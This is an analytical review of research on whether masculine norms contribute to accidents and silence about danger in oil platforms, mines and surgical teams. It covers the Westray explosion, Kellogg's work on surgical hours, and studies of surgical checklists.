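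If a supervisor feels that an injury on his team means he has failed as a man, he has a reason to prevent injuries but also a reason to keep them quiet. A father who fears losing his job has the same two reasons. This fear had some basis. Jim told Adams that the company had sacked a supervisor over a job that went beyond its permit, and had given two other men final warnings. Tim, however, said that his team owned up to mistakes because he and his partner Mickey would deal with the problem without shouting. Even on such a team, a supervisor might not pass on to the company everything his men tell him.

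Adams asked the men directly what masculinity meant to them, which may have shaped his findings. A man who works safely for the sake of his children will describe that as masculinity if he is asked about masculinity. A woman on the same platform might give the same reason for being careful. The interviews show that men can see caution as fully compatible with manhood, but not that ideas about manhood made them cautious.

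Adams also argues that researchers who measure a single "safety culture" by averaging workers' survey answers may miss a risky minority. Suppose that 30 workers rate the importance of safety rules at 9 out of 10 and five rate it at 2. The average is 8, so the platform looks fine, but any one of those five men could hurt somebody.

When Adams returned for his second trip, most of the risk-takers he had spoken to had moved to other sites. So a platform can become more careful because risk-takers leave, even if nobody changes his mind. Something similar may have happened in the Gulf, where aggressive men were unlikely to be promoted and researchers could interview only those who had stayed. Moving such men elsewhere improves one platform's record, but it may transfer the danger to another crew.

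Adams relied on interviews, observation and company documents, not injury records, so it remains unknown whether the New Tigers actually got hurt more often.

### Appraisal and hidden injuries

In *Surviving the Rigs*, Collinson (1999) found that workers on North Sea installations held back accident reports despite what he calls an "all-pervasive safety culture". He connects this to the company's performance assessment system. When an employer judges people by their safety record, they have a reason to make that record look good.

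Adams (2022), in *Examining oilmen's notions of 'fatherhood masculinity'*, describes the two weeks Collinson spent in 1990 on a platform that was under new management and introducing new safety measures. Workers hid injuries, failed to report risks and pressed one another to keep to the old ways. According to Adams, the men saw the new rules as an attack on what made them oilmen, such as hard work, stoicism and getting the job done no matter what. But he says Collinson's final conclusions were less about masculinity than about the men's resistance to monitoring.

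Appraisal is the simpler explanation for hidden injuries, since it requires only that people want to keep their jobs. In Personnel Today's *Oil union alarmed at unreported accidents*, an offshore union, the Offshore Industry Liaison Committee, made a similar complaint. It claimed that within a few weeks several workers had returned onshore with broken arms and toes, and that many staff expected to be sacked if they reported an injury. It also accused companies of hiding injuries for commercial reasons. Industry representatives denied that the problem was widespread, and neither side was neutral. The small group of offshore workers interviewed by Whyte (1995) repeatedly brought up managers' attitudes and cost-cutting.

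Appraisal is a weaker explanation for why men would discourage one another from reporting injuries. If the company assesses each worker separately, a man protects himself by hiding his own injury, but he gains nothing by mocking a colleague who reports one. Pressure from workmates would then point to a norm, though not necessarily a masculine one. But if the whole crew shares a bonus for a clean record, every report costs everyone money, and greed would explain the mockery equally well. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether workmates still discourage reports where there is no group bonus.

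Collinson's platform and the two in the Gulf all had prominent safety programmes, but workers who reported mistakes or accidents were treated differently. In the Gulf, a man who admitted a million-dollar mistake joined a club and became the subject of a joke. On Collinson's platform, an accident could count against a worker in an assessment. This suggests that how workers are treated after they report matters more than how often managers talk about safety. The comparison is only suggestive because the platforms were in different countries and the visits were about a decade apart.

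Collinson's findings are another reason to be cautious about the 84 per cent figure. A slogan like "no one gets hurt" might make an injured man feel that he had let everyone down. Ely and Meyerson saw men admit mistakes on two platforms, but that doesn't show that workers throughout the company reported their injuries. An audit could compare the company's accident log with medical records or compensation claims, as researchers did for the builders of Denver's airport.

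### Injury rates and blowouts

Even an accurate injury record would be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In April 2010, a blast on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused one of the worst oil spills in history, according to Hazards, a British magazine that campaigns for workplace safety. The rig's owner, Transocean, said the crew had previously gone seven years without a lost-time accident, an injury that keeps someone off work.

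Gloves, harnesses and careful lifting prevent many everyday injuries, but process safety depends on things like valves, cement and the correct reading of pressure tests, so a man who clips on his harness every day for seven years can still misread a gauge.

A manager can learn almost nothing about whether a rig is well run from seven years without a blowout, because blowouts are rare. If a well-run rig had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blowout each year and a badly run one had a 1 in 100 chance, the good rig would get through seven years without a blowout 99.3 per cent of the time, and the bad rig 93.2 per cent of the time.

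Even a disaster barely raises the usual injury rate. If a rig has 120 people on board, each working 12 hours a day, they work about 3.7 million hours in seven years. If the only harm in that time is an explosion that kills 11 people, the rate is 0.6 injuries per 200,000 hours. A second rig working the same hours, where 22 people broke a finger and nobody died, would have a rate of 1.2 and look twice as dangerous.

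Even if Shell's gentler culture did cut accidents by 84 per cent, its platforms may have had far fewer crushed hands and been no less likely to blow up. The shutdown authority and the tolerance of expensive errors are probably the parts of the programme most relevant to a blowout, because a worker who suspects that pressure is building has to be willing to stop production and risk being wrong. To test this, a company could count how often workers stop the platform, have engineers check how many of those stops were justified, and track the later careers of the workers who made them. Engineers should also look for cases where the warning signs were present and nobody stopped production, since a low number of shutdowns might mean either that the platform is safe or that the crew is afraid to stop it.

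Whether masculine norms contributed to the Deepwater Horizon blowout cannot be determined from the rig's injury record. The crew might have been macho about pressure tests but careful about harnesses, or they might have been badly managed without being macho at all. Settling the question would require evidence about how decisions on the well were made, including who had doubts, whom they told, and how the others responded.

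## Fieldwork in mines and on building sites

Researchers in mines have heard men call safer work unmanly and mock a colleague for wanting to stop a dangerous job. Some crews clearly have a norm against caution, but it is much less clear how many accidents the norm causes. At the Westray coal mine in Canada, where 26 men died, bad management explains the disaster better than the miners' ideas about manhood do.

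### The Westray explosion

The Westray mine in Nova Scotia exploded at 5:20 a.m. on 9 May 1992, killing everyone working underground. According to *The Westray Story*, Richard's (1997) report of the public inquiry he led, sparks from a cutting machine probably lit methane, a gas that seeps out of coal. The methane exploded and threw coal dust into the air, and the dust then exploded throughout the mine within seconds.

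Good ventilation would have cleared the methane, but Westray's was grossly inadequate. The larger blast would have been prevented by stonedusting, which is mixing powdered rock into coal dust so that it cannot explode. The company left this to volunteers, who did it occasionally on overtime after 12-hour shifts.

Richard writes that managers appeared to regard safety-conscious workers as "the wimps in the organization". The phrase is his, not a manager's, but it suggests that men at Westray lost respect if they were cautious. In *Institutional Bases of Identity Construction and Reproduction*, Wicks (2002) goes further and attributes the miners' conduct to their identity. He argues that the men felt obliged to behave in certain ways as miners and as patriarchs, and that they followed some rules because doing otherwise was inconceivable.

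"Inconceivable" looks too strong given the testimony to the Westray Mine Public Inquiry. The inquiry's *Organization and Management at Westray* describes several people who recognised a danger and acted on it.

| Who | What worried them | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners in a main tunnel, May 1991 | The roof was moving | Left, against a supervisor's orders | The roof fell, and the mine manager dismissed their concerns and implicitly threatened their jobs |
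| Mick Franks, electrician | Faults such as burning cables | Wrote them down seven or eight times | Nobody fixed them, and he began to tick that everything was good |
| Wayne Cheverie, mechanic | Hazards such as a cutting machine with no methane detector | Told his supervisors, but kept safety concerns out of his written reports | The mine exploded the morning after the shift in question |
| Jay Dooley, senior supervisor | Practices that other mines did not allow | Raised them with the underground manager | The manager told him, "You do it like I say or you won't be here" |
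| Three members of the safety committee, January 1992 | Miners' complaints about safety | Met a government inspector | Nothing changed |

Some miners quit. The workforce narrowly rejected one union in January 1992, but another union's recruitment drive succeeded that spring, too late to make a difference.

Cheverie's case is the most useful for distinguishing fear of the boss from fear of looking weak. He told his supervisors about hazards in person but did not put them in writing, because he thought this would bring "undue hardships". Fear of seeming timid would have given him more reason to keep quiet in person than in writing. Supervisors and miners understood that the company would fire anyone it caught complaining to outsiders.

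Pressure to produce made this worse. Nova Scotia's law required each mine to have examiners whose only duty was to check for gas, dust and other dangers. Westray gave this work to the foremen, who also had to meet production targets and could not shut down a working area without the underground manager's approval. One foreman, Fraser Agnew, testified that getting more coal would have meant putting his men at even greater risk. The company also paid a bonus based solely on output.

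After the explosion, the mine manager, Gerald Phillips, publicly blamed the miners. Somebody had tampered with methane detectors to keep the cutting machines running, and miners sometimes blocked the air supply to one group of workers to send more to another. But Richard concluded that the mine would have exploded even without the miners' unsafe practices, so bravado would not explain the deaths even if it lay behind all of them.

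The warnings reached people who could have acted, so a failure to speak up does not explain what happened either. Managers knew that the levels of gas and dust were hazardous. On 29 April, inspectors ordered the company to clean up or treat the coal dust immediately. One of them returned on 6 May but did not check whether the company had complied.

If masculinity contributed to the Westray mine disaster, it probably did so through the managers. A manager who despises caution can do far more harm than a miner who does, because he controls the ventilation. But a manager may also neglect ventilation because he wants more coal. In The Tyee's *Westray Mine Explosion* (2016), Alan Doyle says the mine was "run through intimidation". He describes a foreman ordering a worker named Robbie to take a sparking bulldozer back underground if he wanted to keep his job. In Doyle's account, the foreman said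 nothing about Robbie's courage.

Wicks's point about patriarchs may still help explain why such threats worked. Gordon Walsh, a former Westray miner, recalls in OHS Canada that workers and the community desperately wanted the promised 15 years of work from the mine. As at Marikana, a man who thought it was his duty to support a family had more to lose if he was fired. However, the same threat would also frighten a woman with children to feed.

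Westray's injury record did not reflect any of this. Eleven days before the explosion, Phillips went to Montreal with Eugene Johnson, a miner chosen by draw, to accept a national award for the best safety record. Johnson was among the 26 men who died in the explosion. The judges had relied on the company's own figures for working time lost to injuries.

### Why safety training failed in Australian coal mines

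Australian coal companies had spent years training miners in safety and were frustrated that the training did not change what miners did underground. To find out why, Somerville and Abrahamsson interviewed and observed 20 mine workers and seven trainers from a mines rescue service for *Trainers and learners constructing a community of practice*.

The trainers taught with simulations and written procedures, but the miners learned safety by doing the job. Somerville and Abrahamsson also argue that the two groups worked in different places but kept up the same masculine "storylines", familiar plots from which people learn who they are and how someone like them behaves. In one, a real miner learns about danger by facing it, so he has little to learn in a classroom.

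This explanation has two parts, and only one involves masculinity. A new miner may copy the men beside him because he wants their respect as a man. He may also copy them because they know the mine and the simulator was nothing like it. A student nurse might learn more from the ward than from a manual for the same reason. To separate the two, a company could have the most admired miners on each crew teach the safe method at the coal face. If newcomers then adopted it, the earlier training would have failed mainly because of where it took place or who taught it. If the crew mocked even these men for being careful, the masculine norm would be the bigger obstacle.

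In *Can new technology challenge macho-masculinities*, Abrahamsson and Johansson (2020) describe an Australian mine whose culture was so committed to risk-taking and competition that it cancelled out years of training. They also describe Eveline and Booth's research on another Australian mine, where men called the training centre "The Fairyland". Some men there refused to learn to drive huge computerised trucks because women were good at driving them and the trucks had come to seem like women's machines.

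At the same mine, some men endangered women operating the loaders by dumping ore in unsafe places. More often, men did not tell women about hazards because they did not want women in the mine. Most research considers a different link between masculinity and hidden danger, in which men keep quiet because they fear a warning would make them look weak. A survey that asked men whether they felt able to speak up would miss those who felt able to warn women but chose not to.

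Loyalty can also keep men from reporting incidents. International Coal News reports on a survey of underground coal miners in New South Wales, where "mateship", or loyalty among friends, was associated with strong teamwork and a reluctance to report all incidents. The miners also rated their companies and supervisors lower than workers in other industries rated theirs. A man might hide a workmate's mistake to keep him out of trouble with managers neither of them trusts. If loyalty is the main reason for silence, miners should be more willing to report a fault nobody caused, such as a cracked roof bolt, than one a friend caused. A man who fears seeming timid should be reluctant to report either.

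Masculinity in the mines was also changing. In *Changing storylines and masculine bodies in Australian coal mining organizations*, Abrahamsson and Somerville (2007) found that old masculine practices were still strong, but that taking care of their bodies was becoming more important to miners. Abrahamsson and Somerville see this care as a way to be a proper miner while following the rules. A man who values his strength has a good reason to protect his back, just as the fathers on the Point Delta platform had a reason to get home safely. But he may still ignore methane, because it causes no pain before it explodes.

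If ideas about manhood block safety training, a company could try to change those ideas directly. Dean Laplonge, a consultant on gender in mining, has done this kind of work for Western Australia's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum. It led to the department's *Toughness in the Workplace Roadshow Report* (2011) on workshops about toughness and masculinity. *Gendered behaviours and safety* (2012), a first-person account of a project of this kind in Quarry Magazine, describes borrowing from gender audits and action research, in which researchers try to change a workplace while they study it.

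That account assumes that "masculinity demands men take risks in their daily lives". A study would need to test that claim, so the project is better evidence of what consultants believe than of what causes accidents. A consultant who sells workshops also has an interest in finding a problem that workshops can solve. Miners might discuss toughness frankly for an afternoon and then work exactly as before, as they did after their safety training. To find out whether workshops change how miners work, the regulator could offer them to half of the interested sites, chosen at random, and have inspectors count hazards at all the interested sites a year later.

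### Remote control in a Swedish iron mine

Managers can also change the job itself so that it no longer calls for a tough man. Abrahamsson and Johansson studied what happened when an iron mine in northern Sweden, with about 1,700 miners, began to automate. They drew mainly on visits in 2005 and 2013–2014, and held 25 interviews and more than 100 informal conversations. They call the mine "Mountain Ltd." and describe it as a constructed case because they added material from other mines, so a reader cannot always tell whether two details come from the same workplace.

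When one miner wanted to stop a job for safety reasons, his workmates sneered, "Are you chicken or what?" Abrahamsson and Johansson also report that men worked over an open shaft without safety gear and ignored carbon monoxide alarms.

Few of the miners fully lived by the macho ideal. Andersson, whose 2012 thesis Abrahamsson and Johansson cite, found a small, outspoken group who opposed anything new and another small group who welcomed new technology and women. Most men belonged to neither. Several of them insisted that miners were no longer macho, yet they loved to tell stories about the hard old days. These stories kept alive the idea that a real miner does dangerous work by hand. A newcomer who hears them at every break could easily think his workmates admire risk more than they do.

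In the mid-2000s the company moved some of the men who drove loading machines to a control room on the seventh floor of an office building, with a view of the mountains. For about a year they kept wearing work clothes and changing in the locker room after each shift, although the work no longer made them dirty. Men underground called the control room "The Seven Heaven" and its staff "the velour workers", meaning that they were soft.

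The ridicule here targeted control-room work, which was safer by design, regardless of whether a particular man had been brave. If it discourages miners from moving to the control room, more of them will stay near the rock face, where they can get hurt. Abrahamsson and Johansson don't report how many men turned down a transfer for this reason.

Miners also had reasons to dislike automation that did not depend on concerns about masculinity. Danger helped to justify their high wages, and the union cited it in negotiations. If mining became ordinary industrial work, the company could more easily pay them less or replace them. Wearable sensors would let managers track miners' locations. Some of the automated equipment also worked poorly at first.

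The miners also had informal rules for protecting one another from management. They kept the pace of work down and had hiding places. The Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard described this kind of solidarity in 1961 without mentioning gender. Such solidarity could make a mine safer, because a crew that refuses to hurry has less need to cut corners. But it could also make men take risks for each other, which Andersson found miners did partly out of a sense of moral obligation.

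Abrahamsson and Johansson looked at resistance to safety rules as a way men can show their masculinity, and say they did not study safety itself. This is a reasonable way to learn about masculinity, but researchers who begin by treating resistance as a display of masculinity are likely to find masculinity in it. We therefore cannot tell from the study how much of the resistance was about wages or surveillance.

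The control room staff at the mine eventually came to work in jeans, and the share of women among the miners rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to almost 15 per cent in 2015. But men began to treat work with the old technology as men's work and work with the new technology as suitable for anyone. *Masculinities in transformation at male-dominated workplaces* (Abrahamsson, Johansson and colleagues, 2024), a synthesis of 70 texts from two decades of research, concludes that changes in gender patterns in mining do not depend mainly on technology.

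If the mine's injuries fell as the macho ideal faded, automation could explain both, as on Point Delta.

### From one crew's norms to its accident rate

A researcher who spends a year with one crew can learn how its members treat a man who stops a job, but will probably see too few injuries to know whether that treatment affects the injury rate. At a rate of three injuries per 200,000 hours, a careful crew of 40, each working 2,000 hours a year, would average 1.2 injuries a year. If mockery of caution doubled the rate in a macho crew of the same size, that crew would average 2.4. By chance alone, the careful crew would have two or more injuries in about a third of years, and the macho crew would have one or none in nearly a third. A researcher who spent a year with each could easily conclude, wrongly, that mockery prevents injuries.

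Researchers would need a year of complete injury records from about 20 crews of each kind to reliably detect even a doubling in injuries, and more if the crews differed in other ways. That is too many crews for fieldworkers to live with. Surveys can cover that many, but they may measure the norm inaccurately. In the survey of Australian coal miners, for example, respondents reported whether risk-taking was common at their site, but not whether men thought it manly.

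Building sites may be the best place to combine the two methods, because workers often change crews when a job finishes. A researcher could follow a roofer from a crew that laughs at harnesses to one that doesn't. If he uses a harness only with the second crew, his temperament cannot explain the difference.

Researchers could use the Swedish index of macho culture in construction to choose sites with high and low scores, then do a few weeks of fieldwork at some of them to see whether the scores match how crews treat cautious men. Inspectors could then count unclipped harnesses, which are far more common than falls and can be counted without relying on anyone to report them. The researchers would still have to compare sites with similar heights, pay and deadlines, because a crew in a hurry may both mock harnesses and leave them off to save time.

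## Surgery: status, silence and patient outcomes

When a surgeon takes a risk, the patient bears it, so fear of injury does not restrain a surgeon as it might restrain a miner or roofer who wants to look brave. Patients under anaesthetic cannot object, so they depend on the rest of the team to warn the surgeon. Surgical complications are far more common than blowouts, so researchers can compare thousands of operations.

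*Is the "Surgical Personality" a Threat to Patient Safety?* (Bosk, 2006) discusses an operation on a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia. The surgeon was inserting a port, a device under the skin that carries drugs into a vein. He had trouble reaching the vein and began shouting at the staff. On his next attempt, the guidewire appeared to enter the left ventricle of the boy's heart. The X-ray technician and the anaesthetist both noticed, but neither spoke, because the surgeon had a reputation for berating people who offered advice on "his case".

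The boy's blood pressure fell. The anaesthetist now demanded that the surgeon drain the sac around the heart immediately, but the surgeon insisted on removing the port and closing the incision. The boy got worse for ten minutes, then improved as soon as the team drained the fluid. He needed another operation weeks later, and part of his chemotherapy was delayed.

Silence explains only the first part of this harm, since the anaesthetist did eventually speak and the surgeon ignored him. The case also doesn't show that masculinity was involved, because a bad-tempered boss would be enough to explain what happened.

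### Iron men and the 80-hour week

*Operating Room* (Kellogg, 2009) gives better evidence of a masculine norm. Kellogg spent 15 months observing two American teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore. Interns, in their first year of surgical training, worked about 120 hours a week. A national rule would limit all trainees to 80 hours from July 2003, after campaigners argued that exhausted doctors endangered patients. Both hospitals prepared a year early by adding three trainees to the night shift, so that interns could hand over unfinished routine work in the evening and go home at seven instead of nine.

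Many senior trainees and qualified surgeons opposed these handovers. They admired the "iron man", a surgeon who could withstand any hardship, including extremely long hours. They boasted that they "trusted no one" and were the "first ones there and last to leave". Some wore their surgical masks around their necks long after leaving the operating room.

Senior trainees also punished interns who tried to go home on time. They rolled their eyes at handovers and gossiped about the interns to the qualified surgeons, several of whom told Kellogg that they then spent less time teaching those interns. Interns who stayed late got interesting operations, were forgiven for small mistakes and were included in the practical jokes. After a year, interns at Advent worked about 80 hours a week, while those at Bayshore still worked about 100.

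Part of this resistance was explicitly about gender. In MIT News' *A different operating procedure*, Kellogg describes defenders of long hours calling the reforms "feminine" and mocking reformers as too weak for the old way. *Making the Cut* (Kellogg, 2012) explains how such labels can break up an alliance. Defenders link a reform to its lower-status supporters, and higher-status supporters then withdraw for fear of losing their own standing. If people call shorter hours feminine, a man who wants them risks seeming less masculine.

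Hierarchy and convenience could explain much of the resistance, but money does not, because the trainees' salaries were fixed. Senior trainees did not want to do paperwork they considered beneath them, and surgical custom forbade juniors from asking seniors to help with routine tasks. Many also believed handovers were bad for patients. One told an intern, "The problem with handoffs is that things fall through the cracks." Some night staff then caused this problem themselves by pretending to forget the tasks interns had given them, which disrupted the next day's operations.

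Kellogg attributes the change at Advent to places where reformers of every rank could talk without defenders present. This fits Granovetter's account of thresholds, since an intern who knows that a senior trainee will back him has less to fear in going first. But Advent also gave one of the night jobs to an intern partway through the year. Interns could then hand work to someone of their own rank, which made the hierarchy less of an obstacle. Senior trainees took on routine work too, so this staffing change cannot have been the only reason for the change Kellogg describes.

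Women were generally more open to shorter hours than men. Yet Bayshore, where 39 per cent of the trainees were women, kept the old practice, while Advent, with 26 per cent, abandoned it. Two hospitals are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison shows that a group can keep a masculine norm even when it includes many women.

The resistance did not appear in the official records. Kellogg's thesis, *Challenging Operations* (2005), reports that regulators found 97 per cent of the hospitals they reviewed fully compliant after the rule's first year. Trainees told reporters they were under great pressure to understate their hours. A later study, which Kellogg cites in *Operating Room*, found that interns' hours met the limit in only 33 per cent of general surgery programmes. The two figures cover different sets of programmes, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the official one.

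It is less clear that the iron man ideal harmed patients by tiring surgeons. In a trial published in 2016, Bilimoria and colleagues randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to follow the standard limits on shift length or to waive them. The medical-device company Transonic quotes the researchers as concluding that the risk of death or serious complications "did not differ significantly". Both groups kept the 80-hour weekly limit, so the trial did not test a return to 120 hours. The result does suggest that a masculine norm can be strong and unpleasant to live under without measurably affecting patients.

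The ideal may also have weakened since Kellogg's fieldwork. According to the American College of Surgeons (2019), several surgical specialties have adopted shift work, with 12-hour schedules and designated days off.

### Surgeons' behaviour and their patients' complications

Observations of surgeons by the sociologist Bosk in the 1970s suggest that a surgeon can operate well without being abrasive. One surgeon he shadowed tyrannised nurses and trainees, and held himself to the same severe standards. This surgeon seemed to confirm the argument some people make in defence of abrasive surgeons, that the same temperament makes them good at operating. But several of his colleagues achieved the same results while treating people with respect.

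Bosk thinks the "surgical personality" is misnamed because the behaviour, though real, consists of humiliating subordinates, which bosses do in every kind of workplace. He traces some of it to surgery's long association with the military. He explains it more by authority than by manhood, although the image of the surgeon as a Hemingway hero, calm under pressure, clearly involves both.

The stereotype of the arrogant surgeon might silence people even when the surgeon is kind. *The Evolving Surgeon Image* (Logghe, Rouse and colleagues, 2018) calls the stereotype largely a relic, but suggests that colleagues who expect arrogance may be unusually submissive. A nurse who has worked with one tyrannical surgeon might keep quiet around the next before finding out what he is like. The paper also mentions a female surgeon who put down an instrument so hard that she broke a technician's finger, so men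 are not the only ones who behave this way.

In *Association of Coworker Reports About Unprofessional Behavior by Surgeons With Surgical Complications* (2019), Cooper, Spain and colleagues studied 13,653 patients of 202 surgeons at two American academic medical centres. For each operation, they counted the reports coworkers had made about the surgeon's unprofessional behaviour in the previous three years, then checked whether the patient had a complication within 30 days.

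| Reports about the surgeon | Patients | Any complication | Relative increase after adjustment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,916 | 10.7% | – | 0.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 2,650 | 12.6% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| 4 or more | 2,087 | 14.1% | 11.9% | 1.2% |

The unadjusted rates rose steadily with the number of reports, but the patients of surgeons with many reports were also sicker and had more contaminated wounds. After Cooper and colleagues adjusted for such differences, patients of the surgeons with the most reports did no worse than patients of those with one to three. The overall association was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and the differences in deaths were not significant.

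Even this may overstate how firm the evidence is. The analysis used the patient as its unit of analysis, but patients of the same surgeon share that surgeon's skill and habits, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients would.

The reports are also an imperfect measure of rudeness. Some described poor or unsafe care, such as a surgeon who wiped a bronchoscope on the bedsheets and then used it on the patient. That surgeon's patients could well have more infections even if he were polite. The most frightening surgeons might also have few reports because people are too afraid to report them, as with drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units.

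An experiment provides better evidence that rudeness itself can do harm. In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin and colleagues had 24 neonatal teams treat a simulated premature baby. A visiting expert made mildly rude remarks to randomly chosen teams and neutral remarks to the rest. The teams that heard the rude remarks scored lower on diagnosis (2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.2) and on carrying out procedures. They also shared less information and asked for less help. This is close to the proposed way that ridicule leads to harm, but the expert did not mock anyone for being cautious or unmanly.

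Two large studies compare male and female surgeons in Ontario. *Comparison of postoperative outcomes among patients treated by male and female surgeons* (Wallis, Ravi and colleagues, 2017) matched 104,630 patients on characteristics such as their age and illnesses, their surgeon's age and experience of the operation, and the hospital. Within 30 days, 11.1 per cent of women surgeons' patients and 11.6 per cent of men's died, returned to hospital or had a complication, a difference of about five patients per thousand. The researchers found no difference in emergency operations, where patients rarely choose their surgeon.

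In *Surgeon Sex and Long-Term Postoperative Outcomes Among Patients Undergoing Common Surgeries*, Wallis, Jerath and colleagues (2023) followed about 1.2 million patients for up to a year after surgery. Within 90 days, 12.5 per cent of female surgeons' patients had died, been readmitted or had complications, compared with 13.9 per cent of male surgeons' patients. After adjustment, patients of male surgeons had 24 per cent higher odds of dying within a year.

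These results are compatible with men making bolder decisions, but they may have other explanations. About 81 per cent of American general surgeons were still men in 2015, and women may have needed to be better than their male colleagues to become surgeons. Referring doctors may also send female surgeons different patients in ways that hospital records do not capture.

Neither a surgeon's sex nor a count of complaints measures masculine norms. The 2017 study also matched patients by hospital, so it would miss a norm that harmed the patients of male and female surgeons alike, as would Kubo's comparison within departments.

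Monton (2025), in *White Coats, Hidden Costs*, did measure the norm, by asking 215 American doctors about masculinity contest culture in their organisations, using statements much like those in the Swedish construction index. Doctors who described more of this culture also reported more rude treatment from colleagues (a correlation of 0.47) and more burnout (0.33). All the answers came from a single survey, so these correlations may simply reflect unhappy doctors answering every question negatively.

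Contest culture scores did not differ significantly between specialties, but only 16 of the doctors were surgeons. Comparing them with the 199 other doctors would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence against surgery's macho reputation. Scores were also no higher in mostly male workplaces than in others, which is another sign that counting men is a poor way to measure the norm.

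Monton measured the norm but did not ask whether doctors spoke up about danger or whether patients came to harm. Cooper and colleagues and Wallis and colleagues have data on outcomes, but they did not measure the norm. Researchers could study both together by giving Monton's questionnaire to surgical teams whose hospitals already record complications.

### Inviting warnings and requiring pauses

If silence harms patients, a surgeon could ask the team for warnings, or a hospital could require everyone to stop and talk.

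*Disrupted Routines* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2001) examines 16 hospitals that were learning a new kind of heart operation. In the usual operation, the surgeon opened the chest and clamped the aorta by hand. In the new one, the surgeon worked through a small cut between the ribs and blocked the aorta with a balloon inside it. The surgeon could not see or feel the balloon, so the anaesthetist had to watch it on ultrasound and tell the surgeon if it moved. In every such operation, an anaesthetist who hesitated to interrupt, as in Bosk's case, could endanger the patient.

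All the teams had similar training, but some adopted the operation successfully while others gave up or hardly used it. In the successful teams, surgeons presented the operation as something the whole team had to learn and said they needed to hear from the other members. Nurses and technicians on those teams found it easier to speak up. Neither the hospital's prestige nor the surgeon's seniority explained which teams succeeded.

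The surgeon was formally in charge in every hospital, so hierarchy alone cannot explain why some teams spoke up and others did not. How surgeons use their authority may still matter. A surgeon who admits that he will miss things makes it safer to contradict a superior and also shows that a respected surgeon can have doubts. The study cannot separate these effects. It also measured whether hospitals adopted the operation, not whether speaking up saved lives.

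A surgical checklist is meant to get people talking, whatever the surgeon's manner. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items and three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, and discuss what might go wrong.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, comparing about 3,700 patients before the checklist with about 4,000 afterwards. Ontario later introduced checklists across the province. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted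 one, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, even though the sample was large. The confidence interval for complications runs from a 10 per cent fall in the odds to a 3 per cent rise, which rules out a drop close to the eight hospitals' fall of more than a third.

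Differences in method may explain part of the contrast. The eight hospitals volunteered and had no comparison group, and their staff knew that researchers were watching. Local data collectors there looked for complications, whereas the Ontario team relied on administrative records, which miss many of them. Complications also fell at the four sites in rich countries, from 10.3 to 7.1 per cent, so poverty in some of the eight hospitals does not fully explain the contrast.

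How teams used the checklist could also explain the difference. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but a completed form does not prove that anybody stopped to listen, just as reports of full compliance with the 80-hour rule did not prove that interns had gone home. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who answers a nurse's request for the pause with "Let's get going without all this time out nonsense." If the team then ticks the boxes, the hospital will record a completed checklist, and the nurse will have learned not to insist next time.

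In a follow-up to the eight-hospital study, Haynes and colleagues (2011) found that complications fell most where staff attitudes to teamwork and safety improved most, with a correlation of 0.71. This suggests that the pause works better when norms change too. The evidence is weak because it comes from only eight hospitals, and staff may have become more positive because they saw fewer patients come to harm.

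Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist in random order across surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Checklists can therefore work, although ordering hospitals to use them may not. A checklist can also help without changing anyone's willingness to speak, since it reminds the team to give antibiotics before the first cut.

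None of these studies measured masculine norms. To find out whether such norms make a required pause fail, observers could record whether people stop working and whether the surgeon answers their questions. They could then compare teams that use the same form and have the same staffing but regard admissions of doubt differently.

### Silence between equals

Hierarchy is the obvious explanation for silence in surgery, and one way to test it is to study colleagues who have no authority over each other. For *How power, expertise, and hierarchy influence voice on patient safety*, Mawuena and Wilkinson (2024) interviewed 24 surgeons and 12 anaesthetists at two West African teaching hospitals. The two specialties had separate departments and chiefs, and neither had formal authority over the other.

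In the interviews, rank alone does not explain when doctors warn each other and when they defer. If it did, doctors of equal rank would warn each other freely, and juniors would defer to seniors in both departments.

| Who saw a danger | Whose expertise it concerned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A trainee anaesthetist thought a consultant surgeon had skipped an essential scan for a blood clot | Partly his own | He fetched senior anaesthetists, who cancelled the operation |
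| A consultant anaesthetist thought two professors of surgery were about to operate on a patient whose blood would not clot | His own | He refused to give the anaesthetic until they brought clotting factors |
| A consultant surgeon saw equally senior colleagues in another specialty do something unsafe | The colleagues' | He told them to look again, but offered no further advice |
| A consultant anaesthetist saw a less senior surgeon struggling with a keyhole operation | The surgeon's | He advised opening the patient up, the surgeon declined, and the patient needed a second operation |

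Whether doctors spoke up depended on their authority over the subject as well as their rank. They challenged people well above them when the danger fell within their own specialty, particularly because their own bosses would support them. They hesitated when it fell within someone else's, even if they were equal or senior to that person.

Rank still had a strong effect. Trainees rarely warned senior doctors in the other specialty about that specialty's work. One trainee anaesthetist said that instead "you just keep quiet and watch and hope nothing bad [harm] happens." Surgeons also found nurse anaesthetists easier to work with than doctors, because the nurses saw surgeons as superiors. A consultant anaesthetist said more bluntly that surgeons could bully the nurses.

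The lack of a clear chief also caused problems. One anaesthetist said that surgeons and anaesthetists fought over who was "the big man in theatre", and sometimes did not communicate until they had settled it. Each side suspected the other of raising safety concerns to win. This suspicion was sometimes right, as one senior trainee admitted that anaesthetists who were tired or feuding with a surgeon might find flimsy excuses to postpone an operation. A hospital that counted warnings would include these false warnings, and a surgeon who has heard several of them may ignore a real one.

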